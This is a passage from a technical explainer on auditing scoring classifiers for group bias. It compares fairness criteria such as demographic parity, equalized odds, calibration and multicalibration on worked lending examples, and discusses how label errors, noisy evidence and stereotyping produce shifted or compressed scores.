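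Labels are a growing problem for tests like these, because researchers increasingly use language models to produce them. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini label over 16,000 machine-generated texts about 34 identity groups. To check its accuracy, they also gave it an older set of texts that people had labelled. It mislabelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.96 for texts about Christians but only 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. If an auditor used such labels to compare average scores within each class, the labelling model's errors could look like bias in the classifier or hide real bias.

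## What the standard fairness criteria detect and miss

Instead of measuring level and spread, an auditor can test a classifier against a standard fairness criterion. These criteria are formal conditions on how scores or decisions may differ between people or groups. They were not designed to separate unequal treatment from stereotypical judgement, and a badly biased model can pass several of them.

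In the formulas below, s is a person's score, t is the threshold, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

P(s ≥ t | group A) = P(s ≥ t | group B)

At a threshold of 0.50, the bank accepts 50% of group A. The shifted model fails because the bank accepts only 25% of group B, and the flat model fails because it accepts all of them. The compressed model passes because the bank accepts 50% of group B, but it fails at 0.55, where nobody in group B reaches the threshold. The shifted model also passes at some thresholds, such as 0.45, where people in group B with a true probability of 0.6 just reach the threshold and the bank accepts half of each group. Passing at one threshold therefore doesn't rule out either bias.

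Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, avoid this problem with "strong demographic parity", which requires groups to have equal acceptance rates at every threshold. They prove that the average gap in acceptance rates over all thresholds is zero only if the groups have identical score distributions. All four faulty models fail this test. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) proposes an approximate version, because exact parity is almost never achievable when the usefulness of the scores also matters.

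A weaker version requires only equal average scores. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) calls it weak demographic parity. It tests only level, so the shifted model fails while the compressed and flat models pass.

Even strong demographic parity does not test whether people get the scores they deserve. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little data on the second group. For example, the earlier model that scores group B at random passes at every threshold because both groups have the same score distribution.

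Correct models also fail parity when groups really differ. The third group from earlier has true probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. If its members get exactly those scores, the bank accepts 25% of them at a threshold of 0.50, half the rate in group A.

### Equalized odds and balance

Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds instead, which compares people who had the same outcome:

P(s ≥ t | Y = y, group A) = P(s ≥ t | Y = y, group B), for y = 1 and y = 0

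Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the share of repayers (y = 1) whom the bank accepts, and the same false positive rate, which is the share of defaulters (y = 0) whom it accepts. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the same true positive rate.

At a threshold of 0.50, the bank accepts the 200 people in group A with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Of these, 60 + 80 = 140 repay and 60 default. In the whole group, 200 people repay and 200 default, so the true positive rate is 140/200 = 0.7 and the false positive rate is 60/200 = 0.3.

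| At a threshold of 0.50 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Group B, shifted | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Group B, compressed | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Group B, shifted and compressed | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, flat | 1 | 1 |
| Group B, random scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Equalized odds, which compares true and false positive rates between groups, detects the random scores, but the compressed model still passes. The compressed model fails at a threshold of 0.55, where both rates are 0 for one group. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) averages the gap in a chosen rate over all possible thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on any one threshold. For the compressed model, the average gap is 18 percentage points for both rates, compared with 15 for the shifted model.

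The previous section's balance test, which compares average scores within each true class, doesn't require a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) treats equal averages among positive cases and among negative cases as two separate conditions. All four faulty models fail both. But balance can miss a difference in spread within a class. One filter from the previous section scores harmless comments about one group at 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21, and other harmless comments at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are equal, so the filter passes the balance test, but it would fail equalized odds at some thresholds, such as 0.25.

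Both criteria can also indicate bias where there is none. With correct scores for the third group, the bank accepts 46% of that group's repayers and 13% of its defaulters, compared with 70% and 30% in group A. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues more generally that a single threshold applied to accurate risk scores will usually produce different error rates when the groups' risks differ.

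### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated within a group if its scores match the rates of positive outcomes there:

P(Y = 1 | s = v, group) = v, for every score v that the classifier gives

The shifted model fails calibration because its scores for group B are all 15 points too low. For example, 60% of the people in group B who score 0.45 repay. The compressed model also fails, because only 20% of those who score 0.47 repay, while 80% of those who score 0.53 do. The flat model is perfectly calibrated because everyone in group B scores 0.5 and half of them repay.

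So the compressed model fails a test that the flat model passes, even though the compressed model ranks the members of group B correctly and the flat model doesn't distinguish between them. Gopalan and colleagues describe the same effect in a population where half the cases are certain to be positive and half negative. A score of 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated. Moving each score very slightly toward the true outcome makes the predictions better but leaves them far from calibrated.

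Whether the compressed model passes can also depend on how the auditor bins the scores. Auditors usually have to use bins because few people have exactly the same score. If one bin runs from 0.45 to 0.55, it contains all of group B, with an average score of 0.50 and a repayment rate of 50%, so the model passes. If that bin is split at 0.50, the lower bin has an average score of 0.48 but a repayment rate of 30%, so the model fails.

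Calibration detects errors of level more reliably. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* examines scores from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, in Broward County, Florida. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point gap persisted across the scale. This is close to the shifted pattern, because the scores overstate women's risk at every level.

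However, the same work uses a looser definition of calibration, under which people with equal scores must have equal rates of positive outcomes in each group, whatever the score is:

P(Y = 1 | s, group) = P(Y = 1 | s)

According to the work itself, a score that ranks everyone backwards can meet this condition. The shifted model also meets it, but only because no member of group B has the same score as any member of group A, so there is nobody to compare. An auditor should therefore check which definition a claim of calibration relies on.

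A version for decisions, called predictive parity, requires that accepted people repay at the same rate in each group, and likewise for rejected people. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, describe it as the condition the developer of COMPAS used to defend the tool. At a threshold of 0.50, 70% of the accepted people in group A repay. In group B, 80% repay under the shifted model, which fails, and 70% repay under the compressed model, which passes.

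The flat model is perfectly calibrated, which shows a known weakness of the criterion. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes giving every member of a group the group's average as a "specific way to discriminate while satisfying calibration". The score is right on average for the group, but it hurts the group's most qualified members. In group B, the 100 people with a true probability of 0.8 get a score of 0.5, so a bank with a threshold of 0.55 turns all of them away.

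*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) compares this to redlining, in which lenders deliberately relied on coarse information such as neighborhood to deny loans to well-qualified minority applicants. It also shows that a decision maker can favor a group by ignoring differences among its members. The flat model can disadvantage or favor a group, depending on the threshold. The paper found no evidence that organizations had intentionally built risk scores this way.

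*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) explains that an auditor with only scores and outcomes can't detect this kind of manipulation. It adds that calibration often holds by default when the training data contain enough features that predict group membership. Passing a calibration test is therefore weak evidence that a model scores people as individuals.

### Combining calibration with balance

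The flat model passes calibration but fails balance, and a model usually can't satisfy both. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibration within groups and both kinds of balance can hold together only if the model predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. All three can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions is approximately true.

The proof needs little algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negative cases and y the average score of its positive cases. Calibrated scores average to the base rate, so

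(1 − b)x + by = b

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different base rates, the equation gives each group a different line, and the two lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

For unequal treatment, a failure of balance doesn't prove an error of level when base rates differ. The third group's scores are correct but fail balance, and making them match group A's averages would mean giving up calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts are accurate, but the first city's mayor could complain that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's.

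For stereotypical judgement, the exception for equal base rates is the useful part. It follows from the equations of Kleinberg and colleagues that calibrated scores have an average among positive cases of

b + variance of the scores / b

For group A this is 0.5 + 0.05/0.5 = 0.60, and for group B under the flat model it is 0.5 + 0 = 0.50. So if two groups have equal base rates and calibrated scores, balance holds exactly when their scores have the same variance. An auditor in this situation can use calibration to rule out the shifted, compressed and random scores, and balance to rule out the flat ones.

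The impossibility result concerns average scores, but calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at a given decision threshold shared by both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) work out when this is possible in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. Their method eliminated the gap in error rates on COMPAS data while keeping the scores calibrated. But equal error rates at one threshold don't rule out a difference in spread, as the compressed model shows.

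### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues respond to the weakness of calibration by applying it to many more groups. A classifier is multicalibrated for a collection of subgroups if it is calibrated, within a small margin of error, on every subgroup in the collection:

P(Y = 1 | s = v, subgroup) ≈ v, for every subgroup and every score v

The subgroups can overlap, and they don't have to be legally protected groups. For instance, the collection could include every subgroup defined by a combination of four attributes. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes the approach as a bridge between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals.

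If the collection contains only groups A and B, the flat model passes. Now suppose that the 200 members of group B with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 are those with a good payment record, and the auditor adds them as a subgroup. The flat model gives them all a score of 0.5, but 140 of them (70%) repay, so the model fails with a gap of 0.2.

The test depends on choosing subgroups that differ in merit. If the auditor split group B by birth month instead, about half of each subgroup would repay and the flat model would pass. The auditor also can't use subgroups defined by the outcome, since the people who repaid always do better than their predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to subgroups that can be identified efficiently from the data available at prediction time.

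Gopalan and colleagues present multicalibration as a protection against "algorithmic stereotyping", their term for stereotypical judgement. Since full multicalibration can require a great deal of data, they study a series of cheaper conditions. The first two, which must hold approximately on each subgroup, are:

- Degree 1, or multiaccuracy: the average of (Y − s) is 0, so the average score equals the rate of positive outcomes.
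- Degree 2: the average of s × (Y − s) is also 0.

Higher-degree conditions multiply (Y − s) by higher powers of the score. If a classifier meets the degree-2 condition exactly, then within each subgroup its scores have the correct average, their variance is no larger than that of the true probabilities, and their covariance with outcomes is never negative. Multiaccuracy does not guarantee the last two properties. In one example, an ordinary logistic regression is multiaccurate on four overlapping groups, yet in one of them people with higher scores tend to have worse outcomes.

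The limit on variance prevents overconfidence. Suppose half of a population has a 70% chance of a positive outcome and the other half has a 30% chance, and a model scores the first half 1 and the second half 0. The scores have the right average, but their variance is 0.25 when it should be 0.04. A degree-2 test on the whole population would detect this.

An upper limit on variance doesn't prevent stereotypical judgement, which is the opposite error. On group B as a whole, the flat model meets the degree-2 condition exactly, since its variance is 0. The compressed model nearly meets it, with an average s × (Y − s) of 0.0045, and would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. Gopalan and colleagues designed these conditions to give similar results for similar scores, unlike ordinary calibration, so the conditions barely distinguish the compressed model from the flat one.

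The choice of subgroups determines the minimum spread. If the collection includes both the better and the worse half of group B, multiaccuracy alone requires their average scores to be 0.7 and 0.3. The standard deviation in group B then can't be lower than 0.20, which is close to the correct value of 0.224. An auditor who suspects stereotypical judgement will therefore gain more from adding informative subgroups than from testing a higher degree.

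Very small subgroups get little protection, because the average error permitted within a subgroup equals the overall tolerance divided by the subgroup's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up half the population can have an average error of 0.02. For a subgroup of 1%, the permitted error is 1, so the condition doesn't limit its scores.

### Individual fairness

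Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They express it as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. When there are two outcomes and the score is the probability of one of them, D can be the difference between the two people's scores.

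In the running example, the natural choice for d is the difference in true probability. Two neighbors in group B whose true probabilities differ by 0.2 get scores that differ by 0.2 under the shifted model, 0.02 under the compressed model and 0 under the flat model. None of these differences exceeds 0.2, so all three models are individually fair *within* group B. Nearly constant scores meet the condition especially easily.

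The models fail only when the auditor compares members of one group with members of the other. A person in group A and a person in group B who both have a true probability of 0.8 should get the same score, but the compressed model gives the first 0.80 and the second 0.53.

Individual fairness limits how differently a classifier can treat similar people, but it doesn't require the classifier to distinguish people who differ. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists as a drawback that the criterion compares only similar individuals. To detect stereotypical judgement within a group, an auditor needs a condition that sets a minimum difference in score between people who differ in merit. The slope of score on evidence measures this difference.

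Individual fairness handles real differences between groups better than demographic parity does. Dwork and colleagues show that it guarantees parity only if the groups are close together as measured by d. Groups A and B are identical, so any individually fair model must give them the same score distribution. The third group's true probabilities are 0.15 lower than group A's, and correct scores, which are also 0.15 lower, satisfy individual fairness.

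This criterion depends on d, which someone has to choose. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose d or a civil rights organization could propose it, and that it should be public. Adding up differences in people's attributes isn't enough. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who have very different attributes but may have a similar risk of stroke. A poor choice of d can also hide bias. If d treats people from different postal codes as very different, and groups A and B live in different postal codes, the criterion places almost no limit on how far the two groups' scores can differ.

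### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person would have got the same prediction as a member of another group. Applied to scores, their condition is

P(s with group set to A = v | x, g) = P(s with group set to B = v | x, g), for every score v

where x is what the classifier knows about the person and g is the person's actual group. Testing this requires a causal model, which specifies how group membership affects everything else. The auditor infers the person's background traits from the evidence, changes the group, and then recalculates every feature that the group influences before calculating the new score.

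Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding test than changing a label. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group without using race. Changing only the race on the application would not change the price, because the car would still be red. In the causal model, changing the race also changes the choice of car, which reveals the overcharge.

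The simpler test compares a matched pair that differs only in group. *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference in score within the pair an individual bias score. In the running example, the two tests agree because the groups differ in nothing else. Under the compressed model, moving a person from group A to group B changes the score by +0.27, +0.09, −0.09 or −0.27, depending on the person's true probability. The average change is 0, and the average absolute change is 0.18.

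All four models fail, because the condition applies to each person separately. But an audit that reports only the average change would miss the failures of the compressed and flat models. The average absolute change detects either bias, and the individual changes show which one is present.

Counting changed decisions can also hide the problem. Lohia and colleagues summarize individual bias as the share of people who would get a different decision if their group were changed. For the compressed model, this share is 0% at a threshold of 0.50 and 50% at 0.55.

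Correct scores for the third group may or may not be counterfactually fair, depending on why its members repay less often. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers turn down qualified members of one group, who then default more often because they have no job. In that world, group membership causes default, so even a perfect prediction of who will default is counterfactually unfair.

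### Why every criterion needs a measure of accuracy

The table below shows the results, including those for a model that scores everyone in *both* groups 0.5. It also includes correct scores for the third group, which a good criterion should pass. The multicalibration test includes the better-qualified half of each group as a subgroup. The table omits the shifted and compressed model because its results are the same as the shifted model's.

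| Criterion | Shifted | Compressed | Flat | Random scores | 0.5 for everyone | Third group, correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity at 0.50 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Demographic parity at every threshold | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Equal average scores | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Equalized odds at 0.50 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
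| Equalized odds at every threshold | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Balance for both classes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Calibration within each group | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Multicalibration | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Individual fairness within the group | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Individual fairness between groups | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
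| Counterfactual fairness | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Depends on the causes |

Multicalibration is the only criterion that every faulty model fails and the correct model passes. This works because the auditor already knew which members of the group were better qualified and had outcomes that confirmed it.

The model that gives everyone 0.5 passes all the other criteria, although it doesn't separate good risks from bad ones. Researchers have known this from the start. Dwork and colleagues note that treating everyone identically always satisfies individual fairness, and Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction satisfies equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues add that when base rates are equal, a single score for everyone satisfies calibration, balance and parity at once. All three teams therefore look for the most accurate classifier among those that meet their conditions.

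An auditor who reports only whether a model passes leaves out this second half of the method. Most of these criteria limit differences between groups, which a developer can remove by making the scores worse for everyone. If the compressed model squeezed group A's scores in the same way as group B's, it would pass every test in the table except calibration and multicalibration, but nobody in group B would be better off.

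The audit should therefore also report how accurate the scores are. The average squared gap between score and outcome is 0.20 with correct scores and 0.25 when everyone gets a score of 0.5. The AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

The auditor has to calculate these figures for each group, because the overall figure can hide poor scores in a small group. If group B made up 5% of the applicants, replacing its correct scores with flat ones would raise the overall squared gap only from 0.2000 to 0.2025. Within group B, the squared gap would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, as high as if the model used no information about the applicants except their group.

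## How each bias gets into a model

An auditor has to find the cause of a bias before choosing a remedy, because two models can give a group the same scores for different reasons, and a fix that works for one may not work for the other. If a model scores group B too low because its training labels are wrong, more labels of the same kind won't help. If group B's scores bunch together because the bank knows little about its members, spreading the scores out will only make the model overconfident.

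### Causes of a wrong level

The simplest cause is labels that are biased against one group. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show a quarter of group B's repaid loans as defaults. A model that can tell the groups apart and fits these records perfectly would give group B scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.375. The standard deviation also falls by a quarter, so label errors in one direction reduce the spread as well as the average.

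Errors in both directions can shrink the spread of the scores while leaving their level right. If the bank recorded the wrong outcome for a random 45% of group B's loans, a person with true probability p would appear to repay in the records with probability 0.45 + 0.1p. That gives 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, the same scores as the compressed model's. An error rate of 45% is extreme, but even 10% would cut the spread by a fifth. In all these cases, the model looks perfectly calibrated to an auditor who checks it against the same faulty records.

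When people supply the labels, they can rate one group too low or too high on average. Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Evaluation Processes*, cite findings that women get lower competence scores than equally qualified men in hiring and peer review, and note that algorithms can reproduce such gaps in past data.

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, discuss traffic cameras in Chicago, where in 2020 households in majority-Black ZIP codes got tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas. The cameras probably don't distinguish between drivers by race, but speed limits and driving conditions differ across the city. If an insurer trained a model to predict tickets and treated its scores as the risk of dangerous driving, equally careful drivers could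 get different scores. The gap may not be entirely an error, though. Black Chicagoans were twice as likely as white ones to die in a traffic accident in 2017, so an auditor would need data on accidents as well as tickets.

Records also depend on where people look. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of police officers who stereotype a minority as criminal and therefore observe and record more of its crimes.

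A text classifier's scores for a group can be at the wrong level even if every label is right. Suppose developers find comments about a group mainly by searching for abuse, so their training data contain all the toxic comments but only one in ten of the harmless ones. The odds that a comment about the group is toxic are then ten times too high in the training data. A model that learns this adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the log-odds of every comment that names the group. A comment with a true probability of 0.1 scores 0.53, and one with 0.5 scores 0.91, but the order of these comments doesn't change. The early Perspective classifier showed much the same pattern on template sentences.

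### Poor evidence narrows the spread

A narrow spread can arise even when every label is right and the model makes the best possible use of its data. Economists showed this for employers in the 1970s as part of the theory of *statistical discrimination*, in which a decision maker uses group averages to fill gaps in the information about an individual. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) trace this strand of the theory to Phelps (1972) and to Aigner and Cain (1977) in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*.

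Suppose that quality in a group follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An employer can't observe quality directly, but only a signal, such as a test result, that equals quality plus random noise. The best estimate is the straight line that predicts quality from the signal with the smallest average squared error. The slope of this line, r, is the covariance of quality and signal divided by the variance of the signal. Because the noise is unrelated to quality, the covariance is simply the variance of quality:

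r = σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(noise))

The line passes through the group's average, so

best estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × signal

The employer relies on the signal alone if the test is perfect (r = 1) and assigns everyone the group mean if it is useless (r = 0), as in the flat model. The variance of the estimates is r² times the variance of the signal, which simplifies to r × σ²(quality).

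The table compares two groups that have the same distribution of quality but take tests with different amounts of noise.

| | Noise SD 5 | Noise SD 20 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the test results | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Expected estimate for a person of quality 70 | 66 | 54 |
| Expected estimate for a person of quality 30 | 34 | 46 |
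| Share of the group with an estimate above 60 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Chance that a person of quality 70 gets an estimate above 60 | 93% | 7% |

Noise makes test results more spread out, so an evaluator who takes each one at face value produces scores that vary too much. The best estimates allow for the noise and are less spread out as a result. This is why poor information widens a group's scores in some models of bias, including that of Celis and colleagues, and narrows them here.

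Both sets of estimates in the table are calibrated. Among people with an estimate of 54, the average quality is 54, whichever test they took. Some compression is therefore the correct response to poor evidence. If the employer doubled the spread of the second group's estimates to match the first group's, people with an estimate of 66 would have an average quality of only 58. The compressed model, by contrast, isn't calibrated, because its scores vary less than its own information justifies.

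An employer can still exclude a whole group when its estimates are correct. In an example from Patty and Penn, half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified. Among those who pass a test, 80% of the men and 60% of the women are qualified, because the test is noisier for women. An unqualified hire costs the employer twice as much as a qualified hire brings in, so the employer hires only applicants who are at least two-thirds likely to be qualified. It therefore hires every man who passes and no women.

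Because the formula takes the evidence as given, it can show that an employer made the best possible use of a noisy test, but not whether the employer should have used that test. The evidence may be noisy because an employer bought a cheap test, a developer tried the test on only one group, or lenders never kept records on some of their customers. Celis and colleagues point out that an evaluator may need more effort to learn the same amount about a candidate who speaks a different language or has an unfamiliar background. An auditor who finds calibrated but narrow scores should therefore ask who chose the evidence and what it would have taken to get better evidence.

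Poor evidence can also lower a group's average estimate if overrating someone is worse than underrating them. In the model of Celis and colleagues, the average estimate falls as this asymmetry grows. Suppose the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and three times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate of the same size. The employer then minimizes the expected loss by choosing an estimate that has a 25% chance of being too high. With the tests above, the employer would mark the well-measured group down by 3 points and the poorly measured group by 6, although the two groups are equally good.

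### Why less informative evidence costs a group

Even without such caution, noisier evidence can lower a group's average pay. Suppose a firm has a routine job in which everyone produces 50, and a demanding job in which each person's output equals their quality. It gives the demanding job to people whose estimated quality is above 50, and pays everyone what it expects them to produce. Average pay is then 53.6 in the group with the good test and 51.8 in the other. The second group earns less because the firm more often puts its members in the wrong job. If the demanding job were the only one, average pay would be 50 in both groups.

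Escudé and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem, which compares sources of information, to show how general this is. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of skill, and the better-documented group's estimates are a more spread-out version of the other's with the same average. Then no firm pays the better-documented group less on average, and some firms pay it more. If neither group's estimates are a spread-out version of the other's, some firms favor one group and some favor the other.

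This helps settle a disagreement about whether informativeness explains discrimination. Chambers and Echenique (2021) proved that evidence is free of discrimination only if two groups with the same skills can't differ in their evidence. They thought the earlier focus on informativeness was misleading, because pay can differ even if neither group's evidence is more informative. Escudé and colleagues reply that a group is never paid more than the other at any firm exactly when its evidence is less informative. If neither group's evidence is more informative, each group is paid more at some firms and less at others. They interpret Chambers and Echenique's theorem as saying that discrimination is inevitable whenever the evidence on two equally skilled groups differs. However, the theorem covers every conceivable firm, so it doesn't show how large the pay gap is at any real one.

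At the bank's threshold of 0.3, bunched scores helped members of group B get loans. The wage model gives a different result because the firm pays workers what it expects them to produce, so they bear the whole cost of ending up in the wrong job. With a lenient loan threshold, weak applicants get loans they will probably not repay, and the bank bears much of the cost.

The same reasoning applies to who gets an interview. Suppose a firm hires only people with an estimate above 50 and keeps whatever they produce above 50. Interviewing a random person is worth 3.6 points if the interview is as informative as the good test, and 1.8 if it is as noisy as the poor one. If an interview costs 2.5 points, the firm interviews only the first group, whose interviews are more informative.

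### Noisy features without a group label

Groups can get different scores even if their evidence is equally noisy. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, based on a 2020 paper by Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang, imagines a city that wants to hire everyone whose skill is above 0. The city sees only an exam score, which is skill plus noise. The cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes is

−(group mean) × σ²(noise) / σ²(skill)

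If skill and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, an applicant from a group with an average skill of −1 needs a score of 1 to get the job, while an applicant from a group with an average of 0 needs only a score of 0. An applicant from the lower-average group is therefore less likely to be hired than an equally skilled applicant from the other group. This happens even with unlimited data, correct labels and the right type of model.

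According to the post, deleting the group label often doesn't help, because a model lowers its error by inferring the group from other features.

A model with no information about the group makes a different mistake. Suppose two groups of equal size have average qualities of 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the test noise also has a standard deviation of 10. Without a group label, the best straight-line estimate moves each test result a third of the way towards the overall average of 50. This overrates the weaker group by 3.3 points on average and underrates the stronger one by the same amount. With a group label, the average estimate for each group is correct, but people of quality 50 get an average estimate of 45 in one group and 55 in the other. Using the raw test result avoids both problems, but its average squared error is 100, compared with 67 for the estimate without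 the label and 50 for the estimate with it.

A shared formula can also give evidence the wrong weight. Suppose that 90% of people take the earlier test with a noise SD of 5, 10% take the one with a noise SD of 20, and both groups have an average quality of 50. A model without the group label gives everyone's test result a weight of 0.62. The minority's estimates then have an SD of 13.8, although their test is accurate enough to justify only 4.5. Their average squared error is 166, which is worse than the 100 from giving everyone in the minority a score of 50.

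Patty and Penn quote a similar example from Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth. In it, most students hire tutors, take the SAT several times and report only their best score, while students in a minority don't. If a model can't fit both groups, it fits the majority, because the majority contributes more to the total error.

The minority's scores bunch together in the opposite case, when its evidence is better than most people's. If 90% take the noisy test and 10% take the good one, the shared weight is only 0.22. The well-measured minority's estimates then have a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of the 8.9 their evidence supports, and a person of quality 70 gets an average estimate of 54 instead of 66. Similarly, if rent payments predicted repayment very well in a small group B but hardly at all in group A, the model would give them almost no weight, even though the bank had the right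 evidence on group B.

### Compression that the evidence doesn't justify

In Abbasi and colleagues' model of stereotyping, everyone in a group moves towards a single exemplar, which is a member who stands for the group in other people's minds:

p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

Here p is the person's true position on some feature, c is the exemplar's position, and α is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The pull multiplies the group's spread by 1 − α and moves its average a fraction α of the way to the exemplar. Applying the pull directly to group B's true probabilities with α = 0.9 and c = 0.5 gives the compressed model's scores. Changing c to 0.33 gives the shifted and compressed model's scores. A single cause can therefore produce both biases, and the group's average score stays correct only if the exemplar matches the group's true average.

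The formula looks like the one for the best estimate, with 1 − α in place of r. But r depends on how noisy the evidence is, while α can take any value, so the pull can compress scores even when the evidence has little noise.

Abbasi and colleagues apply the pull to the features that go into a model, not to its scores. They suggest that it can happen when developers leave out features that would tell members of the group apart. If the pull only shrank the differences between members, a model with the group label could undo this by giving the features more weight for that group. It couldn't do so if it used the same weights for everyone, or if rounding had erased the small remaining differences. They tested their corrections on synthetic data, so their work doesn't show how common the pull is in practice.

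In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) explain how people form distorted beliefs about a group. In their model, people overweight the types that are most *representative* of the group, meaning those that are most frequent in it relative to a comparison group. For example, people think of Floridians as elderly because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65, even though only about 17% of Floridians are that old.

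Suppose 40% of a group have a 0.2 probability of repaying, 30% have 0.4, 20% have 0.6 and 10% have 0.8, and a comparison group has the same percentages in reverse. A probability of 0.2 is four times as common in the first group as in the second. If people multiply the first group's share at each probability by the corresponding ratio and rescale the results to total 100%, they will believe that 72% of the group have a probability of 0.2 and only 1% have 0.8. They will also believe that the group's average is 0.27 instead of 0.40, and that its standard deviation is 0.13 instead of 0.20.

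The believed spread isn't always narrower than the real one. The model mainly predicts that people exaggerate real differences between groups, in average or in spread, so if one group is more varied than another, people will think it even more varied than it is. Bordalo and colleagues add that the believed spread often shrinks if people forget the less representative types altogether.

Researchers tested the idea on 301 people with pictures of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys. In one version, each group wore 13 purple T-shirts and 12 green ones, and 35% of participants wrongly picked the rarer color as the more common. In the other version, the boys wore blue shirts instead of green ones, so each group had a color that the other lacked. The share who got it wrong rose to 46%, although the girls' shirts had not changed. Results varied considerably across similar experiments, but the pooled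 effect was significant. Evidence about real groups is less consistent. Many studies find that beliefs about race and gender are roughly accurate, while others find that people exaggerate or underestimate the differences.

Such beliefs distort individual scores through the formula for the best estimate. If an evaluator thinks a group's average quality is 45 when it is really 50, estimates fall by 1 point with the good test and 4 points with the poor one. If the evaluator gets the average right but thinks the standard deviation is 5 instead of 10, r falls from 0.8 to 0.5 with the good test, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from 8.9 to 5.6. This compression is an error, because the test is good enough to justify a wider spread of scores.

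### Simple models

Developers also compress scores when they simplify a model. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study models that sort people into cells by a few features and give everyone in a cell the cell's average. They assume that people with the same features are equally qualified whatever their group, but that fewer people in one group have the features that matter.

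One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose that among applicants with good grades, those with a strong essay have a 0.8 chance of doing well and the rest have a 0.6 chance. Strong essays come from 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, and the groups are of equal size. While the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve its predictions. When it stops, it predicts a 0.69 chance for everyone with good grades. It can now improve its predictions by using group, which gives advantaged applicants 0.72 and disadvantaged ones 0.66. For a disadvantaged applicant with a strong essay, the prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.69 when the college stops reading essays, then to 0.66 when it starts using group.

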